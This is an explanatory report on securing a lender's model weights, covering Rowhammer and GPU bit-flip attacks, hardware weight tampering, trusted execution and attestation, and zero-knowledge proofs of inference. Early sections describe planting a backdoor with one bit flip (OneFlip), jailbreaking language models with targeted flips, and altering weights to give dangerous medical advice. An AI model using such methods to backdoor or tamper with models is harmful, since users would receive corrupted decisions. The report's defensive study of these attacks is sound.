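### Planting a chosen misbehaviour

Bit flips that change only the results the attacker cares about are a greater threat to a decision system than flips that reduce its accuracy to 0.1%, because the owner will soon find out that the model is useless.

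OneFlip, which Xiang Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is an attack of this kind. It plants a backdoor in an image-recognition model by flipping one bit in one weight. *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip* quotes the researchers as saying that they chose a weight in the model's final layer. Each weight there sets how strongly one internal feature counts towards one answer. If the attacker makes such a weight much larger, inputs that strongly activate that feature get the attacker's answer, while inputs that activate it only weakly get much the same answers as before. The attacker then needs a trigger that activates the feature.

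Most backdoors enter a model during training, before the owner approves it. This one appears afterwards, so testing the model before approval would not reveal it, but comparing its weights with the approved ones would expose it immediately.

The attacker has to know the weights in advance to choose which one to corrupt. This is an obstacle if the lender keeps its model secret, but not if the model is open-weight. The attacker also needs a weak memory cell where the target bit is stored. On the A6000, GPUHammer could flip about one bit in 500 million, so it was very unlikely to be able to flip a particular bit. GPUThor can flip about one in 75,000, and an attacker who can move the victim's data around in memory can try many times.

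Language models are also vulnerable to targeted bit flips. Lin and colleagues mention in GPUBreach that researchers had already used Rowhammer on GPUs to jailbreak models, which means getting them to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. Coalson and colleagues claim in the full title of *PrisonBreak* (2025) that at most 25 flips are enough to jailbreak a model.

### Altering weights through the server's own hardware

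In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium changed a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform without flipping bits electrically. It shared the research exclusively with CNN, whose report Scripps News carried. In one demonstration, the altered model assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

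An attacker can get in through either a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps to run a data centre, or a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely. With access to the DPU, an attacker can read and change the machine's memory. According to Eclypsium, this takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA told CNN that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks in which a device reads or writes memory directly.

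NVIDIA is probably right that the method is old, but a lender whose settings are wrong is still exposed to it. Flaws in BMCs are also common. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software used in data centres and built nine working exploits. An attacker who gets in this way can choose exact new values for the weights, and doesn't need weak cells, a shared GPU or a particular type of memory.

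### Error-correcting memory

Lin and colleagues found in GPUHammer that ECC on the A6000 slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced the speed of data transfer from memory by up to 12%, and used a little over 6% of the memory, or about 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies avoided these losses by renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

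ECC stops GPUHammer and GPUBreach as demonstrated, and it would repair a single-bit change like OneFlip's. It doesn't stop GPUThor, but it makes the attack slower and much noisier. It does nothing against Eclypsium's attack, because the memory handles the new weight as an ordinary write and stores matching check bits for it.

ECC can also help detect an attack, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. In GPUThor, however, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They recommend stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is activated and refreshes neighbouring rows in time. Both would require new hardware, so neither would protect existing A6000s.

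### Checking the weights during operation

The server can also repeat the hash check on the weights in memory while the model is running. GPUHammer lists checksums among the possible defences but does not measure their overhead. At the fastest GPU hashing speed that Gan and Ghodsi measured, checking an 8.6 GB model once a minute would take less than 0.2% of the GPU's time, and checking a 131 GB model would take about 2.5%.

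This kind of check detects any lasting change to the weights, crude or targeted, whether made by Rowhammer or through a DPU. A simple sum might need less computation and would detect a single bit flip, but detecting changes by an intruder who can write to memory freely requires a cryptographic hash.

The check detects damage only after it has happened. If the lender checks once a minute and finds an altered weight, it has to redo every decision made since the last check that passed. An intruder with write access might also restore the correct weight just before each check. Hashing only the weights would miss GPUBreach's change to the cuBLAS library, so the check should cover the code too. An attacker who controls the whole machine can also make it report the correct hash without computing it. Trusted hardware, which encrypts memory and reports what code is running, is meant to address that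 problem.

The lender has an easier option because its model is so small. It can reread the signed file and verify it before every decision, which leaves an attacker only a moment to alter the copy in memory.

### Number formats that limit the damage

A flip does less harm if the format can't represent enormous numbers. Suppose the lender stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number of sixty-fourths, which covers the range from −2 to just under 2. The weight of 0.4 becomes 26/64, or 0.41. Flipping the top bit turns it into −102/64, or −1.59. The applicant's score rises to +0.86 and the lender wrongly approves the loan, but the other three facts still affect the score, and no flip can produce a weight of 26,208.

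The 8-bit format takes half the memory of FP16 but requires some rounding, and the lender has to sign the rounded version. Large models that use 8-bit weights usually keep a separate scale factor for each group of weights, often in floating point, so a bit flip in the scale factor can still ruin the whole group. Alternatively, the lender could keep FP16 and reject any weight outside the range from −2 to 2. Both measures limit crude damage like GPUHammer's, but they don't stop an attacker from changing a weight to a plausible value such as 0.1, whether by Rowhammer or through a DPU.

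### Separating programs and devices

Rowhammer works only on nearby rows, so an operator can protect one customer's weights from another customer by keeping their data in separate banks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature does this by dividing the memory of some server GPUs into partitions. Lin and colleagues expect it to stop GPUHammer's attack on another customer's model, though they did not test it. They also suggest having the driver change the memory layout on every run, so that an attacker has to search for weak cells again. They warn that this might slow programs down, but give no figure.

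The IOMMU separates devices from main memory. It can block the version of GPUThor that depends on two-bit errors. It is also the standard protection against devices that write to memory directly, so NVIDIA probably had it in mind, among other protections, when it replied to Eclypsium. It doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory from bit flips there. GPUBreach and the version of GPUThor that uses a three-bit error also got past it through the driver. The Next Web reports that after GPUThor, NVIDIA advised customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch the error counts and restrict untrusted programs.

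The operator can also refuse to share a GPU with other customers. This stops another customer from using Rowhammer on the lender's weights, but the lender has to pay for a whole card instead of part of one. It doesn't stop a malicious program that the lender itself installs, such as a downloaded tool or a model file that runs code. GPUBreach and GPUThor both work from an ordinary program on a machine with a single user. It also doesn't stop anyone who reaches the server through its management network. The lender's five-number model doesn't need a GPU, but moving it to an ordinary processor wouldn't protect it from Rowhammer, since researchers have flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte in ordinary computer memory.

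## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

An intruder who controls a machine can read the weights in its memory, change them, and make the machine report the correct hash without computing it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a running program to protect it even from the machine's administrator. It can also give outsiders a signed report of the code and settings it is running, which is called remote attestation.

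### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

Suppose the lender rents a server from a cloud company. The company runs many customers' software on one computer by giving each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the memory among them. The hypervisor can normally read and write all of that memory, so an employee of the cloud company, or an intruder with that employee's password, could copy the lender's five numbers or change the 0.4 to 0.1.

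The two main TEEs for servers, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine. SGX, an older Intel design, protects a single program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the hypervisor never receives. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from putting back an old encrypted page, so the chip also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks it when software accesses memory. Encryption should also make Rowhammer less effective, because flipping a bit in encrypted memory garbles a whole block of data instead of giving the attacker a chosen value.

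Trusted hardware protects the lender against the cloud company's administrators, other customers and anyone on the network. It doesn't keep the server running, since the hypervisor can switch the virtual machine off at any time. It doesn't fix flaws in the lender's own software, and the timing of operations can still leak some information. It also doesn't protect against someone who attaches equipment to the running machine. As Asad and colleagues point out, the customer has to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware while distrusting its software.

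### One launch from start to finish

The lender encrypts its model file before sending it to the cloud, and keeps the decryption key on a key server in its own office. With SEV-SNP, the launch then goes like this:

1. In the factory, AMD fixes a unique secret in tiny fuses inside each chip. A small security processor on the chip derives a signing key from the secret, and AMD issues a certificate for that key.
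2. The cloud company starts the lender's virtual machine. The security processor hashes its initial contents, including the scoring program. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The lender's key server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The security processor puts the measurement, its own firmware version, the virtual machine's settings and the challenge into a report, and signs it.
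5. The key server checks the signature against AMD's certificates and looks for its own challenge in the report. It then compares the measurement and firmware version with reference values, which are the values it expects for approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key. The owner's rules about who may receive decrypted weights take effect here.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts scoring applicants.

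The challenge prevents an intruder from recording a report, altering the software and then presenting the old report as current. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, describes this kind of replay.

The measurement covers only what is in the virtual machine when it starts. If the weights arrive later in a separate file, changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.1 does not change the measurement. The measured software therefore has to include a program, supplied by the lender, that checks the head of risk's signature on the weights before loading them. Attestation then shows that this program is present.

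Attestation also provides little evidence of what happens after launch. According to NVIDIA, it is typically a one-time event at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. But if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the scoring program, the startup report doesn't change. The lender could request a fresh report every hour, but that would mainly confirm that the same software had started.

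### Extending the protection to a GPU

Large language models run on GPUs, and a TEE in the main processor doesn't protect data sent to the GPU. NVIDIA therefore builds a similar feature, called Confidential Computing, into its recent data-centre GPUs. Each GPU has its own signing key, fused in at manufacture. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the processor TEE's report, and the owner releases the model key only if both pass.

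The feature encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. On the HGX B200 and B300, servers with up to eight GPUs, it also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. The GPU has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. On the H100, an earlier GPU with this feature, the weights also sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. The H100 relies on hardware that blocks outside access and on the difficulty of tapping memory in the same package as the chip. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads", but this could mean only the processor's memory. A buyer who needs encryption in GPU memory should ask NVIDIA whether the specific GPU provides it.

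An older research design avoided the need to trust the main processor. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an accelerator (a chip specialised for neural networks) that accepts only a small set of instructions, none of which can output secret data unencrypted. The main processor can schedule the work but can't make the accelerator reveal the weights. The accelerator can also sign hashes of the input, weights, instructions and output, which ties a particular answer to a particular model in a way that NVIDIA's startup attestation does not.

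### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises that its GPUs keep "up to 98%" of their normal inference speed with Confidential Computing on. The company compared the number of tokens (pieces of text) produced per second with the protection on and off, keeping everything else the same. It used an HGX B300, its Blackwell Ultra server, to run a version of the language model Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights in an 8-bit format. The model ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX.

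| Simultaneous requests | Speed lost, prompts of 1,024 tokens | Speed lost, prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|--|--|--|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is about 4.9% for short prompts and 2.8% for long ones, so "up to 98%" describes the better results. These losses are still small for a protection of this kind. But NVIDIA sells the hardware, and it ran the tests with software that its engineers had tuned for this mode. It also says it measured the time to the first token, which matters to a user waiting for an answer, but leaves it out of the results table.

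Small jobs slow down proportionally more because the processor has to encrypt its instructions each time it sends work to the GPU, which adds a fixed delay. If that delay were 10 microseconds (an invented figure), a 50-microsecond job would take 20% longer, but a 5-millisecond job only 0.2% longer. Software can reduce the loss by bundling many small jobs into one. The benchmark only partly fits this explanation. Longer prompts did lose less on average, but with short prompts the loss grew as the number of requests rose from 4 to 128.

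Confidential Computing can slow systems that transfer a lot of data to the GPU, because the encrypted link carries less data per second than the plain one. The slower link only matters when it can't supply data as fast as the GPU processes it, so the GPU has to wait. Confidential Computing can also prevent the GPU from calculating while data is copied, although it can normally do both at once. A chatbot is barely affected because it sends short texts, but a system that streams video to the GPU might well be.

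Academic measurements on other hardware also show small slowdowns, but they can't confirm NVIDIA's figures. Hua and colleagues' GuardNN prototype, built on a reprogrammable chip, lost 0.2% to 3.1% of its speed on four image-recognition models. The prototype kept data secret but didn't check it for tampering, and the chip didn't support secure remote attestation. A bank planning to buy GPU servers would learn more by running its own model with the protection on and off.

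### Proving a single decision on a small device

Suppose the lender installs its model in a cheap terminal at a car dealership. Ordinary attestation can show which software is on the terminal, but not that the software produced the score on a particular application, so the dealer could type in a better score.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, solve this for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside sensors and appliances. Their system uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some ARM chips that sets aside a secure area for keys and other sensitive code. In the lender's case it would work as follows:

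1. The lender authorises the dealer's key and sets a limit, for example 200 scores.
2. For each application, the dealer's software sends a signed request with a counter that goes up every time.
3. The secure area checks the signature, the counter and the limit. It then shields the scoring program from the rest of the terminal's software and runs it without interruption.
4. The secure area signs the result together with the counter and the identities of the program and the model. Anyone with the terminal's public key can check the signature, without seeing the applicant's data.

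The limit makes it harder to reconstruct a model from its answers. If the terminal displayed exact scores, the limit would help the lender very little, because someone could work out all five numbers from five well-chosen applications. Reconstructing a larger model takes far more queries.

Kiri and colleagues tested the system on a development board with a small image-recognition model. Inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) more than without the protection. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds. They leave this out of the overhead because any system that signs its results would need it too. For a device that currently signs nothing, however, the total increase is about 20%. The prototype encrypted only the last three layers of the model and left the rest readable, because encrypting everything would have taken more memory.

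VECoDI needs only 1,523 lines of trusted code, compared with 34,865 if the whole scoring program ran in the secure area. A flaw in the scoring program could still produce false results, but it wouldn't expose the keys in the secure area. The main weakness is that Kiri and colleagues exclude most physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to cause errors. This is serious because the dealer has the terminal on the counter all day.

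### Attacks on the memory bus

Server TEEs have a similar gap. In late 2025, two research groups published three attacks that break them using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
|--|--|--|--|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Broke the memory protection of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
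| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, and signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks at between $50 and $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, gives the $50 figure. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

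All three attacks exploit how server TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form) until the key changes. If the lender's program writes "approved" or "declined" to one fixed address, someone watching the memory bus could submit two applications with known results, note the two ciphertexts, and read every later decision without breaking the encryption. WireTap and TEE.fail use this kind of comparison to recover secret keys. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can capture encrypted data and replay it later.

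Someone has to open the server and install the circuit board, and in TEE.fail the attacker also controlled the operating system. Researchers at KU Leuven mention maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of physical access, and say that their attack leaves no trace.

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel says it made this limit clear in 2021, and it does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning any mitigation of TEE.fail. Although both companies documented the limit, many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine, and that party usually has physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home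 that passes attestation.

Existing countermeasures give only partial protection. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer Xeon processors against attacks that redirect addresses, like Battering RAM. That mode isn't designed to stop an attacker who only reads the bus, and TEE.fail worked on one of those Xeon generations. AMD's newest chips hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues could still read it on the bus.

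A real fix requires new hardware. GuardNN includes a version number in the encryption, so that new data at an old address gets a different ciphertext. This adds little overhead on an accelerator because neural networks use memory in regular patterns, so a few counters are enough. General-purpose servers use memory much less predictably. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier TEEs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave up that encryption to protect 1 TB.

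Some operators have begun to check where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes verifying which organisation manages it, on the grounds that a guarded data centre is hard to enter. A customer can also accept only specific processors known to be in a secure place. Both measures help, but they require the customer to trust the cloud company's guards and staff, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

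### Why one stolen key is enough

The lender's key server can't inspect the chip, so it relies on the report's signature. Only a genuine chip should be able to produce that signature, and a genuine chip signs only what it has measured. But someone who has extracted the signing key can sign anything, even on a computer without a TEE. The forged report can contain the approved measurement, the newest firmware version and the correct challenge, which makes it indistinguishable from a real one. Reports signed with that key are then not reliable evidence, even when they are genuine. The manufacturer can revoke the key only if someone discovers the theft.

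Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with the key they had taken from an Intel machine. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the GPU's work without protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

Attackers can sometimes steal a key without physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and firmware, but SEV-SNP is designed to resist attackers with that control.

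AMD had prepared for the theft of a key from outdated firmware. Each firmware version has its own secret, and hashing the secret for version 5 gives the secret for version 4, and so on down. Nobody can reverse a hash, so a thief who gets the version 4 secret can't work out the one for version 5. But the root secret is at the top of this chain, and an attacker who has it can calculate all the others and forge a report that lists the newest firmware version. Installing that firmware doesn't help, so a cautious customer would refuse all reports from Milan processors.

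### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A stolen key is most useful to an attacker who can also redirect network traffic. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a protocol called TLS to check a certificate that identifies the bank. Some versions of TLS for trusted hardware, known as attested TLS, replace that certificate with an attestation report. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that this allows a diversion attack. The report identifies the software and shows that the hardware is genuine, but it doesn't show whose machine it is. The machine's network name isn't part of the measurement, according to slides from FOSDEM (2026), a software conference.

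An attacker who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world can therefore redirect the lender's connection to that machine and present a forged report. The key server would then send the model's decryption key to the attacker. The lender can prevent this by requiring both the report and an ordinary certificate for the expected server.

In a relay attack, the client checks a genuine report from the right machine but then exchanges data with a different one. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used a program that analyses protocols mathematically to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection. All seven send the report during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up a TLS connection, and none prevented the attack. The attacker needs a temporary key from the protected machine, which could leak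 through a software flaw or weak random numbers.

The draft, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard, advises developers to send the report after the handshake, when it can be tied to a secret that only the two ends share. One vendor, Privasys, switched to this method in September 2026. According to the draft, systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's system as the one that processes WhatsApp messages privately.

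Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing is broken, because the flaw is in one way of building the connection, not in the hardware. Anjuna sells confidential computing systems, but the draft's remedy supports its point. The draft also calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field, partly because its flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than the other attacks it compares. That comparison is weaker than it looks because TEE.fail and WireTap have no score.

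### How far a bank can rely on it

Trusting an attestation report means assuming that the manufacturer is honest, the signing keys are still secret, the firmware works correctly, the reference values are right, and nobody has tampered with the hardware. How reasonable these assumptions are depends partly on whether the lender keeps the server in its own building or rents one in the cloud.

The lender has to trust the manufacturer to be honest in both places. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. That is reasonable for a lender worried about criminals or careless administrators, but less reassuring for a government worried about a foreign government. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has said that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements of digital sovereignty.

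TEE.fail and the attack on AMD's Milan processors have made the secrecy of attestation keys more doubtful. A lender with its own servers can choose recent processors and accept attestation reports only from those chips, so a key stolen from someone else's machine can't be used against it. A cloud customer can do the same only if the cloud company identifies its processors. Otherwise, the lender depends on the secrecy of the keys in every chip it would accept, anywhere in the world.

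Firmware flaws are common but usually fixable. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reported an attack on SEV-SNP that AMD accepted as in scope, unlike the attacks on the memory bus. For another flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the corrected firmware and the minimum version that customers should require in an attestation report. The lender has to install the update itself on machines in its own building. If it uses a cloud, it has to wait for the cloud provider to install the update, but it can withhold the model key until a report shows the new version.

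Location doesn't affect the reference values. A measurement, like a signature, doesn't show that the software is any good. For an auditor, the source of the reference values matters more. If the lender just supplies a list, the lender can include the measurement of a model that the auditor has never seen. The auditor should independently calculate the values from the software and weights that the lender has committed to.

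Physical access matters most, so the better location for the server depends on who distrusts whom. If the lender wants to keep out network intruders, a locked room in its own building works well. A large cloud data centre probably does too, though the lender can't check the guards. But if the auditor distrusts the lender, a server in the lender's building is the worst choice, because the lender could install a $1,000 interposer, extract the key and sign anything. The auditor gets better evidence from a rented server that the lender's staff can't touch, provided the lender and the cloud company don't collude.

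The same problem affects a company that licenses its model to a customer to run on the customer's own machines. NVIDIA promotes its design for this use, and says that model providers need cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract their models. It lists software flaws and interrupted service among the risks the design does not cover, but the list omits physical attacks, even though the customer has physical access to the machines. A licensor could insist on a data centre run by a third party. An auditor who trusts neither the lender nor its choice of data centre would need a proof that doesn't depend on a trusted chip.

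## Cryptographic proofs that the approved model made the decision

An auditor who trusts neither the lender nor the maker of its chips can ask for a mathematical proof that the approved model made each decision. When the head of risk approves the model, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. With every later decision, it sends a proof that the committed weights give that result for that applicant. The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a preprint, describes the same arrangement for companies that sell access to a model.

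The proof fills the gap that a commitment leaves open, since a lender can commit to one model and run another.

### What the lender proves

Call the committed weights W, the applicant's data x, the result y, and the whole calculation F. The lender (the prover) claims that y = F(W, x), and the auditor (the verifier) checks the claim while holding only the commitment to W. A proof system for such claims should have three properties:

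- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the lender follows the procedure, the auditor accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no lender with realistic computing power can make the auditor accept, except with a tiny probability that the designers can calculate.
- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing about W beyond the fact that the claim is true. Formally, someone who doesn't know W could simulate a conversation that looks just like a real one, so a real one can't contain information about W.

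The proof doesn't show which program ran on the lender's server. The lender could run an altered model there, and the proof would still be valid as long as the approved weights give the same result. This doesn't harm the applicant, because only the result affects the loan.

F has to include everything that can change the result. If it covered only the multiplication by the weights, the lender could still change the stored average for years at address or lower the threshold. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint from the company MoonMath.ai about a proof system for language models, therefore has the verifier use two published values: a commitment to the weights and a hash of all the other constants. Both must come from somewhere other than the server that makes the proofs, because otherwise the server's operator could supply values that match an altered model. For a language model, the claim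 also includes a random seed, which is used to choose among likely next words. The seed depends on a random number from the client, so the operator can't pick a seed that produces a particular answer.

### Whole numbers and a special commitment

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 101, for example, 105 is the same as 4, and −1 is the same as 100. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a field.

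The lender multiplies its weights and the applicant's values by ten. The weights for income, debt, missed payments and years at address become (8, −10, −12, 4), and the values of the applicant with five years at the current address become (5, 3, 2, −5). The four products are 40, −30, −24 and −20, which add up to −34. This sum is a hundred times too large because both factors in each product were multiplied by ten, so the bias of 0.2 is multiplied by a hundred to give 20. The total is −14, which is a hundred times the earlier score of −0.14.

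The lender can open an ordinary commitment only by revealing all the weights. It needs one that lets it reveal a single value calculated from the weights and prove that the value is right. In Sable, the prover encodes the list of weights as a list twice as long. The encoding ensures that two different lists of weights differ in more than half of their coded entries. The prover then builds a Merkle tree over the coded list and publishes the top of the tree. When the prover later states a value, the verifier asks for coded entries at random positions and checks that they are consistent with that value. A false value conflicts with so many entries that checking 153 positions, as Sable does, is very likely to expose it.

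The prover also commits to the intermediate values, such as the output of each layer in a neural network, because the verifier doesn't see those either.

### A sumcheck on one loan application

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund and colleagues published in 1992, lets the auditor check a long sum without adding it up. In this short example, the claim is that the four products add up to −34.

The lender first places the four weights at the corners of a square, with coordinates t and s:

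W(t, s) = 8(1 − t)(1 − s) − 10(1 − t)s − 12t(1 − s) + 4ts

At t = 0 and s = 0 this gives 8, the weight for income, and the other corners give the other three weights. The protocol also relies on the formula's values away from the corners. The applicant's values give a second formula, X(t, s), in the same way. The claim is now that W × X sums to −34 over the four corners.

**Round one.** The lender leaves t as a variable, adds up over s = 0 and s = 1, and sends the auditor the resulting polynomial:

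(8 − 20t)(5 − 3t) + (−10 + 14t)(3 − 8t) = 10 − 2t − 52t²

At t = 0, the polynomial equals 10, the contribution of income and debt. At t = 1, it equals −44, the contribution of missed payments and years at address. The auditor confirms that the two values add up to −34, then picks a random number, say 3, as a challenge. At t = 3, the polynomial equals −464, which is 41 modulo 101.

**Round two.** The lender now has to show that W(3, s) × X(3, s), added up over s = 0 and s = 1, is 41. It sends this polynomial:

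(−52 + 84s)(−4 − 17s) = 208 + 548s − 1428s²

The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 208 and −672, which add up to −464, again 41 modulo 101. The auditor picks the challenge 2, where the polynomial equals −4,408, or 36 modulo 101.

The last claim to check is that W(3, 2) × X(3, 2) is 36 modulo 101. The auditor knows the application and calculates X(3, 2) = −38, which is 63 modulo 101. The lender states that W(3, 2) is 116, or 15 modulo 101, and proves it with the commitment. Since 15 × 63 = 945, which is 36 modulo 101, the auditor accepts the sum of −34. Adding the bias gives −14, so the applicant was rightly declined.

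With four products, this takes more work than adding them up, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion products needs only about thirty rounds. Neural networks consist largely of such sums, arranged as multiplications of large tables of numbers (matrices).

### How likely a false claim is to pass

Suppose the lender used the altered weight of 0.1 and claims that the sum is −19, for a score of +0.01. The values of its first polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up to −19, so it can't send the true polynomial. It might send 10 + 13t − 52t². At the challenge t = 3, this equals 86 modulo 101 instead of 41, so the lender must defend a false claim in round two. If it then sends 208 + 593s − 1428s², which passes the check for 86, the result at the challenge s = 2 is 25. The committed weights give 36, so the auditor rejects the proof.

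The lender escapes only if a challenge happens to fall where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two places, so the chance is at most 2/101 in each round and 4/101, or about 4%, over both. In general, a false claim passes a sumcheck with probability at most

n × d / |F|

where n is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomials, and |F| is the number of elements in the field.

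The lender must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. If it knew the first challenge would be 3, it could send 19 − 5t − 52t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −19 but which equals 41 at t = 3, as the true polynomial does. The lender could then follow the rest of the protocol honestly and pass the remaining checks.

A 4% chance is far too high, and a field of 101 numbers has a second flaw, which is that −34 and 67 are equal modulo 101. The lender could therefore present its valid proof for −34 as a proof for 67. With the bias, 67 gives a score of +0.87, and the loan would be approved. To rule this out, the auditor has to know that the true sum lies in a range too narrow to contain two numbers that are equal modulo 101.

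Sable solves the two problems separately. It stores values modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg calculates a limit for every step to show that no result can wrap around. Sable draws the challenges from a much larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, where a false claim about the lender's four products would pass with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁷. For the complete system, which has many more steps, Solberg puts the error of the interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³.

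### Rounding and thresholds by table lookup

Comparing the score with 0 is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the lender can use a public table that lists every possible score beside its decision. The lender then proves that (−14, declined) is a row of the table. Language models need many more lookups, for example in softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries for such steps.

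The lender also uses lookups to prove that it rounded correctly. To prove that −14 hundredths rounds to −1 tenth, it shows that −14 = 10 × (−1) − 4 and that the remainder, −4, is in a table of permitted remainders from −5 to 4. Without the table check, it could claim that −14 hundredths rounds to 3 tenths, with a remainder of −44.

Checking each lookup separately would be slow, so Sable combines them with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 5 and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. It states how often it used each row, and the verifier checks this equation at a random Z:

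1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5)

If the prover had used 7, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7) and nothing on the right could cancel it. But modulo 101, a prover that used 7 exactly 101 times would get 101/(Z − 7), which is 0, and the check would miss the forgery. Sable prevents this by splitting its lookups into groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime modulus. A proof for 4,096 tokens needs about 108 billion lookups, in 103 groups.

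Once the prover has multiplied two matrices, the sumcheck for that multiplication adds comparatively little work. Most of the extra time goes into committing to the intermediate values, proving the lookups, and proving the other small steps that connect them.

### Removing the conversation

An auditor can't send challenges for every loan decision, and an applicant checking a proof a year later is too late to send any. The lender can calculate the challenges itself with a hash, a method called the Fiat-Shamir transform. It hashes the commitment, the claim and its first polynomial, and uses the result as the first challenge. It then adds the second polynomial and hashes again to get the second challenge. Because the lender can't predict a hash, it has to settle on each polynomial before it learns the challenge that follows. Anyone can later repeat the hashing and check the whole proof.

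Hashing makes large fields even more important because a cheating lender can try slightly different false polynomials in private until one works. In a live conversation, it gets one attempt and is probably caught. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success, the lender would need about 25 attempts on average. With Sable's error of 2⁻¹⁰³, someone who could calculate 2⁶⁴ hashes would still have less than a one in 500 billion chance of success, provided the hash function is as unpredictable as cryptographers assume.

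### From small networks to large language models

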